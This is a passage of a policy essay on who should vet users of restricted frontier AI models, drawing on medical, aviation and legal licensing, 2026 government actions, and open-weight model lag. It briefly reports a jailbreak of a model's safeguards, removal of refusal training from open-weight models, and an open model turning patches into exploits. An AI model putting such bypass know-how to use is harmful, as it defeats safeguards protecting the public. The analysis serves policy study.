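| Hears appeals | An administrative law judge, then a state court | The NTSB, then a federal court | The State Bar Court on questions of character, then the Supreme Court | Nobody outside OpenAI |

The professions do not separate these jobs completely. When the Medical Board refuses an applicant, an administrative law judge hears her case but only proposes a decision, which the Board can reject. She has to go to court for a ruling that the Board cannot overturn. A trainee pilot normally pays the examiner who tests him, and may look for one with a reputation for passing people. The FAA reduces that risk by supervising its examiners.

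### Independent of whom

Four groups might want to influence an issuer. Applicants want a license, and sellers, such as flying schools and AI developers, earn money when applicants get one. People already in a profession may want fewer competitors, and the government of the day may want to reward its friends or punish its critics. Every issuer in the table is open to influence from at least one of these groups.

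| Issuer | Applicants | Sellers | The profession | The government of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical Board of California | Independent | Mostly independent | Partly, since 8 of its 15 members are doctors | Partly, since the governor appoints 13 members |
| FAA | Mostly, though pilots pay their examiners | Independent of flying schools, less so of aircraft makers | Mostly independent | Not independent, but a separate agency hears appeals |
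| California Supreme Court | Independent | Independent | Partly, since the justices are lawyers | Mostly, since justices serve 12-year terms |
| OpenAI | Partly, since applicants are also customers | Not independent, since it is the seller | Independent, but it competes with some security firms | Independent in law, less so in practice since June 2026 |

Independence has failed in well-known ways in dentistry, law and aviation, and the repairs are useful models for AI access.

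### North Carolina's dentists

In North Carolina, dentists elected six of the eight members of the board that licensed them. In the 2000s, salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses to stop, and the businesses stopped. State law did not clearly make teeth whitening part of dentistry, and the board never asked a court to decide.

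The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, acted against North Carolina's dental board for shutting out its members' competitors. State agencies are usually immune from that law. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that when active members of a profession control its board, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must come from outside the market, review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto them. States could therefore keep using dentists' knowledge without letting them make the final decision.

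### England's solicitors

Until the mid-2000s the Law Society both campaigned for solicitors in England and Wales and regulated them. Clients had to take complaints about a solicitor to the solicitor's own trade association, which was notorious for delays. Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the system for the government and in 2004 recommended separating the two roles.

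The Legal Services Act 2007 separated the regulation of solicitors from their representation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority sets the rules and admits solicitors, the Law Society represents them, and an ombudsman handles complaints about poor service. The Legal Services Board oversees the regulators, and most of its members must be non-lawyers.

The separation made the regulator more independent but did not guarantee that it would do its job well. In 2023 more than £60 million of clients' money went missing at the law firm Axiom Ince. A review for the Legal Services Board found that the Authority had not acted adequately before the firm collapsed.

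### Boeing's certification staff

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to do much of the checking. The employees who do this work act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the checking itself would take the agency about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

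The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the automatic system involved in both MAX crashes. So even where the FAA made the decision itself, it relied on information from Boeing.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing, and returned part of that work only in 2025. Congress also required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them.

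An AI regulator would be short of experts too. It would need the developer's help to learn what a new model can do, and it might end up approving whatever the developer recommends. Developers also delegate work, as Anthropic does when it leaves background checks to security firms.

### The developer as issuer

Developers have the best information. They test a model before anyone else has it, know what each tier's safeguards block and can often see what approved users do. They can correct a mistake within minutes and approve someone in another country without waiting for a treaty. They already have a working system, while any replacement would take years to build.

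A developer that issues licences also sells the access, which could make it too lenient with some applicants and too strict with others. A bank that spends millions on the API is worth some risk to the developer. A freelancer brings in very little money, and the developer would face a scandal if she turned out to be a criminal, so refusing her is the easy choice.

Developers also compete with some of the applicants. OpenAI's Daybreak includes Defense Factory, a tool that continuously scans code and prepares repairs, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. A company that wants to build a rival scanner on Mythos has to tell Anthropic about its product and ask for permission. North Carolina's dentists had the same kind of conflict. Nothing suggests that either developer has refused a rival to protect its own product, but an applicant refused for that reason would have trouble proving it.

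The lack of an outside appeal also makes ordinary mistakes hard to correct. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user said he was among those OpenAI had removed by mistake. He wrote that he had reapplied and been found "ineligible", and that support staff could not change the result. His account is unverified, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the new result, but nobody outside the company can check.

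### The government as issuer

A government can check applicants against criminal records and intelligence about foreign hackers, which a company cannot do, and it earns nothing by approving them. Courts and legislators can hold it to account, at least when it acts under a published law. In 2026 the US government began to influence who received frontier models, without most of that accountability.

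The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test. Developers may volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other partners receive it. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers may also work with officials to "select trusted partners" for early access.

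The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital that officials leave off the list could not use the order to challenge its exclusion.

### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control, a much blunter power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including those it employed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

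Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 executives, security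 experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern. The government later lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

The directive was a crude rule about users because it went by nationality, which is quick to specify in an emergency but is a very weak predictor of what someone will do with a model. It required cutting off a security team at a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal.

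### Twenty customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers instead of the public, at the government's request. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration had approved the customers. OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Even if OpenAI gave officials the names without asking permission, it probably would not have ignored an objection, because it had just seen a rival lose its two newest models.

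The wider release also had to wait for government approval. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models. The story, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two unnamed people. Quartz (2026) linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that week to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that Glasswing's and Daybreak's partner lists now needed government approval. Quartz and Constantin both relied on CNBC, so neither independently confirms its report.

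A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a Romanian report, adds that the official said government testing is voluntary and companies decide when and how widely to release their models. If "how widely" includes the choice of early customers, the official was contradicting CNBC's sources. Even if the official's account is right, the executive order gives the government a part in choosing partners whenever a developer joins the voluntary scheme.

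### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House and the leading developers agreed on the details of that scheme. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish them and shared them only with selected companies. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month The Information suggested that membership of the trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies were confused about how to get in.

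Since October, the US government has had an acknowledged part in Anthropic's Specialized Access programme. Anthropic reviews every new applicant "in collaboration with the US government" and is working with officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Its guide does not specify who decides if the two disagree.

Requiring an applicant to satisfy both has the opposite effect to the earlier example, in which an attacker needed to fool only one of four developers. Suppose again that each reviewer stops 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of legitimate applicants. With two independent reviews, 1 attacker in 100 gets through, compared with 10 after a single review, but 9.75 per cent of legitimate applicants are turned away. The added security may justify the extra rejections for a tier that covers attack tests on power grids, but not for one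 that thousands of ordinary security teams need.

The latest agreement between the government and the developers concerns the companies themselves. On 3 December, officials met the six signatories of a voluntary accord on AI safety, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's account does not mention the auditors having any say over who may use a model.

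### What the critics object to

Secrecy is the most common complaint. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the system a de facto licensing regime in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, and wrote in June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought officials did not know either and would keep refusing broad releases until they had a standard. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from a looser system, but investors and executives made a similar complaint in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) and wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

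Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use its choice of partners against companies it was in conflict with. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued.

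The government is also a customer, and OpenAI has a separate application route for governments. An official who chose who gets access would decide on applications from other parts of the same government, including some that a developer might prefer to refuse.

These objections mostly concern how the government acted, and several critics accept that it should have some power. Ball considers the security risks serious. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review such decisions. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to demand information from developers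 and evaluate their models.

The FAA publishes its requirements and is subject to outside appeals, which shows that a government issuer can work within these limits. A government could keep intelligence about a particular applicant secret and still publish the general criteria for access.

### Independent Verification Organizations

Other proposals would give the work to private bodies that a government licenses and supervises. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that such bodies could pay technical experts more than a government agency can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. He suggests separate bodies for cybersecurity, biology and the developers' use of AI to build better AI. Fathom, an organisation he is affiliated with, calls such bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

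Ball says the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes very close to this idea. Two California bills from 2025 included parts of the idea. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct.

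Under all these proposals, the private body examines a developer or its models, and the state examines the private body. None of the proposals includes a way to decide whether a particular security tester may use Mythos.

An IVO could, however, check how developers treat applicants. It could review the evidence in a random sample of 400 refusals and decide which were wrong. If it found 20 mistakes, it could estimate the developer's error rate at 5 per cent, give or take about two percentage points. This would cost far less than repeating every review, and would give applicants some assurance that developers were not quietly rejecting competitors. The auditors whom the accord's signatories have agreed to hire could do the same if the companies extended their remit. An audit of approvals would reveal less, because the file of an attacker who was approved looks much like everyone else's.

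Ball acknowledges that IVOs would at first mostly check whether developers follow their own safety rules. Such an audit would not help an applicant whose complaint is about the rules themselves.

### Bodies that could vouch for testers

The United States and Britain have no general licence for cybersecurity work. Anyone may sell penetration tests, as long as the owner of each system agrees. A developer that wants outside evidence about a tester therefore has to use voluntary credentials, of which there are many.

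CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, accredits security firms and examines individual testers. Some clients, including British banks that undergo tests under a Bank of England scheme, hire only accredited firms. CREST also has a code of conduct and can act on complaints. But its member firms help fund it. It had to investigate one large member, NCC Group, after someone published notes in 2020 that appeared to help the company's staff prepare for CREST's exams with details of past questions.

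The UK Cyber Security Council divides the work more carefully by setting the standard for professional titles, from Associate to Chartered, and licensing other bodies, including CREST, to assess applicants. It also keeps a public register. A developer could learn something about a tester's skill and experience from these titles, but they are only certifications.

Since April 2022, Singapore has required a licence from its Cyber Security Agency for any firm or freelancer that sells penetration testing or the monitoring of other companies' systems for attacks. Selling either without a licence can bring a fine of S$50,000, two years in prison or both. Malaysia and Ghana have since introduced similar rules.

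Before granting its licence, Singapore checks whether the business and its senior officers are "fit and proper", for example by looking for fraud convictions, but it does not test their technical skill. The government initially proposed licensing individual practitioners too, but dropped this after the industry objected. A company's own security staff do not need a licence to test its systems, so the licence would help a developer judge a firm that tests for clients but not a bank's internal team.

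### Biosafety committees

American universities that receive federal funding for certain genetic research need an institutional biosafety committee. It must have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution and represent the local community. Before the riskier experiments begin, the committee reviews the project, the laboratory and the training of the people involved.

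A developer could ask this committee to confirm that a project exists and that the committee has approved it. Carter and Butchello recommend a similar check for the most dangerous biological tools. The committee already has the scientific knowledge to do this, and the scientist would have little extra paperwork.

But the university appoints the committee and benefits from the grants its scientists win. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked hundreds of these committees for their minutes and found that many rarely or never met. The committees also exist mainly to prevent accidents. They know whether a laboratory has the right ventilation, but they have no special way to find out whether a scientist means harm. Start-ups and independent researchers often have no committee at all.

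| | Whom or what it covers | Checks skill | Checks background | Compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREST | Firms and individual testers | By examination | Partly, through its requirements for firms | No, though some clients insist on it |
| UK Cyber Security Council | Individuals | By assessment of knowledge and experience | Partly, through a commitment to ethical standards | No |
| Singapore's licence | Firms and freelancers who sell services | No | Yes | Yes |
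| Biosafety committee | Research projects | Checks training | No | For institutions with certain federal funding |

Together, these bodies could supply some of the evidence that developers now collect themselves, although none was designed to judge whether someone should have access to a frontier model. Developers would still check account security and monitor how people use the model.

### Who would pay

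Most issuers of professional licenses charge applicants. This is fair in that applicants benefit, but fees discourage small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software, and these groups may need the tools most. If several issuers compete for applicants' fees, each also has a reason to be lenient. Developers could pay instead, but an issuer that depended on one developer's money might hesitate to overrule that developer.

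Economists tested a way round this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show how much each of these changes contributed, because they were made together, but all of them would suit bodies that vet AI users.

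The issuer would be easy to fund. If it reviewed 20,000 organisations a year and spent ten hours on each, at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $20 million. A few large developers could share that cost through a compulsory levy, and the issuer could then charge applicants nothing. The government would have to set the levy by law, because a voluntary contributor could threaten to stop paying after a decision it disliked.

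### Who would be liable

If an approved user attacks a hospital, the hospital may want to sue the issuer that approved him. Government issuers are hard to sue. In 1973 a fire in a Varig Airlines jet killed most of the people on board, and the airline and victims' families sued the US government because the FAA had approved the aircraft. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was immune, because Congress had left the FAA to decide how thoroughly to check aircraft.

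Private issuers have less protection. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French courts held the certifier liable to many of the women who received the implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar claim because the certifier had no duty to make surprise inspections unless there were signs of a problem.

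It would be more sensible to hold an AI issuer liable for skipping a check that the published standard required than to make it pay for every attack by someone it approved. If it had to pay for every attack, a single one could bankrupt it, so it would approve only large, famous organisations. The issuer should also have to carry insurance, which would give an insurer its own reason to look at how carefully the issuer worked.

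Developers would want protection too, and might reasonably ask not to be liable merely for accepting a valid credential. SB 813 proposed a similar bargain for certified models. But a developer with full legal protection might stop watching what credential holders did, so it should lose the protection if it ignored clear signs of misuse.

### Whether developers would have to accept it

At present, an outside credential supports an application for access but does not guarantee it. Anthropic considers accreditations and certificates when a testing firm applies, but it can still refuse a firm that has all of them. A state medical licence has a similar limit, because a hospital can decline to hire a licensed doctor. But a doctor has thousands of possible employers, while a tester who needs a frontier model may have only two or three developers to choose from.

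At the other extreme, a law could require developers to accept everyone with a valid credential. A developer would then have to serve a credential holder whose past requests looked like preparation for an attack, and the issuer might not know about those requests. A foreign government could also create an issuer that readily gave credentials to its own hackers, unless the law limited which issuers' credentials developers had to accept.

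A better rule would make the credential sufficient for access unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Suppose a tester with a recognised credential applies for Daybreak Red through her small firm. OpenAI could refuse her because the firm's accounts were insecure or because she had lied about a client, but it would have to tell an outside appeal panel why. It could not refuse her simply because nobody at OpenAI had heard of the firm.

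The law would also have to settle whether developers may give access to people without the credential. If they may, the credential is a certification that saves some applicants time, and developers remain the real issuers. If the law forbids such access, the credential becomes a licence, and an applicant whom the independent body rejects cannot go to a more lenient developer. A legislature would need much more confidence in the independent body to make the credential mandatory, because the body's mistakes would then shut people out of every developer's restricted models.

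## Whether restriction works, and what it costs

Even if every developer had to require users to hold a licence, someone without one could download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The ban on unlicensed medicine works partly because a fake doctor needs patients, who may report him. Someone running a downloaded model can work alone, and nobody can take the model back.

### Ways round a tier

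Open-weight models are the most important substitute because their release is permanent. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but users can often remove the training that makes it refuse, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Refusals hardly interfered with AISI's own tests. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not block offensive cyber work.

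People can also get around a restriction by using a model from a less strict developer. Z.ai, also Chinese, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After that, anyone could download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for their own restrictions.

Someone without approval can also use an approved person's account, whether borrowed or stolen. Physical security keys and short-lived credentials make this harder. But the more valuable restricted access becomes, the more effort thieves will put into getting it. *php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, points out that stolen tokens for using AI models are much easier to turn into money than stolen source code.

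Stolen accounts only reduce the share of misuse that a restricted tier prevents, because the developer can close each one when it notices the theft. An equally capable open-weight model makes the tier almost useless, because every attacker can switch to it. The benefit of restricting a model therefore depends on how soon an open-weight equivalent appears.

### How long the lead lasts

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it.

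In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its combined index of many benchmarks, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

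AISI tested cybersecurity skills separately in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

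Two newer studies measure how far behind open-weight models are. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index and found that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

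| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

These figures don't clearly show whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on AISI's tests. The October figure is longer than AISI's, but it comes from different tests and a different model, so it doesn't mean the gap has widened again. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, possibly because developers tune their models to well-known general benchmarks.

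The lag also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. For someone deciding how long to restrict a model, the 64-day figure is more useful, because it is how long the closed model had no open-weight equal. But Raschka compared only models that the public could use. A restricted model may be well ahead of those, in which case its lead would last longer.

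The lead also varies by task. In November the testing company Vals had models carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's best restricted model, according to the Russian site the-geek.ru's report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The two did equally well on some tasks.

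Hacktron found a much larger gap on a harder task. It gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a server they had not seen. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six, while all three open-weight models failed. This was a single task run by an AI security company, but the result fits AISI's finding that the lag was longer on the long attack than on the short tasks. Restricting a model probably achieves little against routine attacks and more against difficult ones.

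### Two early objections

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued against licences for companies that build advanced models. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, which would become harder as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips for 60 days. They concluded that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most and would leave only a handful of companies building the best models.

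Access tiers avoid the first part of this objection because a developer can check its own customers without anyone inspecting data centres. But the argument about time applies even more strongly to tiers, since the measured lead is a few months rather than years.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was more worried about power. He argued that a general-purpose model can always cause harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to limit most people to a narrow, controlled service. The few who have the full model then have an enormous advantage. If AI becomes powerful enough, everyone else will need full access to compete, and some will get it through bribery, blackmail or theft. A thief can easily copy the model, since it is a set of numbers. Howard feared that the groups left with full access could become more powerful than any state.

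He preferred to regulate what people do with AI and to protect the things an attacker would need. For example, if DNA printers could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers instead of restricting everyone's computers. He also thought society would be safer if its best security researchers could all study the same models.

The two objections can hardly both be fully right, because approved users keep a large advantage only if others, including attackers, can't soon get an equivalent model. The measured lag suggests that both are partly right, with approved users having exclusive use of each model for some months. But if developers restrict every new model, the same companies could always be a few months ahead, and Howard's concern about power would apply even though each restriction was temporary.

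### What defenders do with a few months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar ones. Mozilla's Firefox browser is the clearest example.

Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find and fix 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox. Two versions later, it fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

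Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the restricted model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering out their false alarms. But an attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws, and Mozilla found them first.

A software fix protects people only once they have it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update, and anyone who reads the changes can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks, which it did for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore lose part of their lead if they take too long to send users the update after revealing the fix.

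A five-month lead is long enough to repair a browser, but other software takes far longer to update, and a hospital could not update every old server in that time. In October 2026 a researcher with access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 69 per cent of the websites whose language is known. He worked with PHP's maintainers to repair them. Hacktron still expected some systems to remain vulnerable for months or years, because their owners lack the staff to update them or can't readily take them offline.

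How much harm the restrictions prevent is also uncertain. A few weeks before the PHP flaws became public, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He thought that GLM-5.3 had already matched Mythos's capabilities and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's release. He reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and admitted that in saying "fine" he had understated the expensive work ahead.

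By 26 October Hacktron had seen many attempts to exploit the PHP flaws but no convincing public evidence of successful large-scale attacks. Attackers may have found the flaws hard to use, or victims may not yet have noticed. The October evidence doesn't establish what would have happened in April, when Mozilla had only begun its repairs.

### How long a restriction should last

A simple formula shows how the benefits and costs of restricting a model change over time:

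*net benefit = h × q × min(T, L) − c × T − F*

- *h* is the harm that misuse would cause each month if the developer did not restrict the model.
- *q* is the share of that harm that the restriction prevents.
- *T* is how many months the restriction lasts.
- *L* is how many months pass before anyone can get an equally capable model without vetting.
- *c* is what the restriction costs legitimate users each month.
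- *F* is the cost of setting it up.

The term *min(T, L)* means the smaller of *T* and *L*. The restriction prevents harm only while it is in force and attackers have no equivalent.

Suppose that *h* is $10 million, *q* is 0.8, *c* is $3 million, *F* is $5 million and *L* is five months. A five-month restriction prevents $40 million of harm and costs $15 million to legitimate users plus $5 million to set up, for a net benefit of $20 million. A 12-month restriction still prevents only $40 million of harm, because attackers can switch after five months, but it costs legitimate users $36 million. With the same $5 million setup cost, the net loss is $1 million.

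The table repeats the calculation for other values of *L*, in millions of dollars.

| Months until an equivalent appears | Net benefit if the restriction ends then | Net benefit if it lasts 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | −17 |
| 5 | 20 | −1 |
| 7 | 30 | 15 |

In this model, the developer should lift a restriction when an equivalent appears, as long as the restriction prevents more harm each month than it costs (*h × q* greater than *c*). Otherwise, the developer should never impose it. The result also depends heavily on *q*, the share of harm prevented, which nobody has measured for an access tier. If *q* were only 40 per cent, for example because stolen accounts were common, the five-month version would just break even.

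The dollar figures are invented, and the formula makes several assumptions that may be wrong.

The $40 million benefit assumes that the harm prevented in those five months is prevented for good. But an attacker who has to wait may carry out the same attack in the sixth month. If half of the prevented attacks were only delayed, the benefit would fall to $20 million, and the five-month restriction would again break even. Repairs matter so much because an attacker who later gets a good enough model can't exploit a flaw that the system's owner fixed during the delay.

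The formula also assumes that an equivalent arrives all at once. Attackers will probably be able to do easy tasks with an open-weight model months before they can do hard ones. The developer could then lift the restriction in stages, starting with the easiest tasks.

Finally, the monthly cost to legitimate users may fall once they can also use the equivalent. If it dropped from $3 million to $1 million after the fifth month, a 12-month restriction would have a net benefit of $13 million, which is no longer a loss but is still less than $20 million.

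A developer cannot know *L* in advance. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer could therefore commit to reviewing each restriction whenever a new open-weight model comes close to the restricted model on independent tests, rather than choosing a date. It would still need to look beyond the average score, since one dangerous ability that the open-weight model lacks might justify keeping part of the restriction.

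Biology differs from cybersecurity in how much harm misuse could cause and how long defences take to deploy. An epidemic could cause so much harm that even a restriction with a small chance of preventing one would be worthwhile. But developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes longer than updating software, and could easily take longer than the lead lasts. AISI's figures cover only cybersecurity, not how long a lead in biology would last. If it were short, most of the protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

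### What economists found about licensed work

Economists have studied the costs and benefits of professional licences for decades. Their results give some idea of what access tiers might do, though they mostly concern jobs in which the customer bears the risk.

Some American states license occupations that others do not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) used these differences to estimate how licensing affects workers and consumers. A licence takes time and money to obtain, so fewer people do the job and prices rise. Licensing may also improve the quality of the work, in which case customers will be willing to pay more. In a 2018 conference paper, *Occupational Licensing, Human Capital, and Labor Supply*, Kleiner and Soltas proved that, in their model, the effect on employment is enough to show whether the gain in quality outweighs the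 added cost. If customers valued the better quality more than it cost, they would buy more of the service and employment would rise.

Employment fell, although the workers who remained earned more and worked longer hours. Kleiner and Soltas estimated an average loss of 12 per cent of the occupation's surplus, which is the total value that workers and consumers get from the work beyond what they give up for it. Workers bore 70 per cent of the loss and consumers 30 per cent. Consumers got about 80 cents' worth of better service for every extra dollar they paid. Workers recovered about 60 cents through higher wages for every dollar of training the licence required.

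The comparison works only for occupations that some states license and others don't, so these averages don't apply to surgeons, whom every state licenses, or to airline pilots, whom the federal government licenses. Kleiner and Soltas also found that the effects looked better in occupations where licensing was more common.

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where Americans hire people for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the building trade magazine JLC. The website showed a professional's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could see whether customers became more likely to hire someone once the licence appeared. The licence made little difference. Customers paid much more attention to reviews and prices, and a separate survey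 confirmed this. According to the working-paper version, states with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied.

Satisfaction is an incomplete measure, because a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring causes a fire ten years later. The comparison between states may also partly reflect other differences between them.

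The evidence on costs is the most likely to carry over to AI models. If only approved firms can use the best models for penetration tests, fewer firms will offer those tests and they will be able to charge more, so clients who never applied for a licence will pay for the restriction. The approved firms may also come to like the restriction, as licensed workers often do, because it keeps out competitors.

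Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of a 12 per cent loss does not apply to AI access tiers, because it counts gains and losses to workers and consumers, whereas the tiers exist to protect third parties. A tier that imposed the same loss on its users could still be worthwhile if it prevented a few serious attacks. Applying for access also takes weeks rather than years of training, so the burden on each applicant should be smaller.

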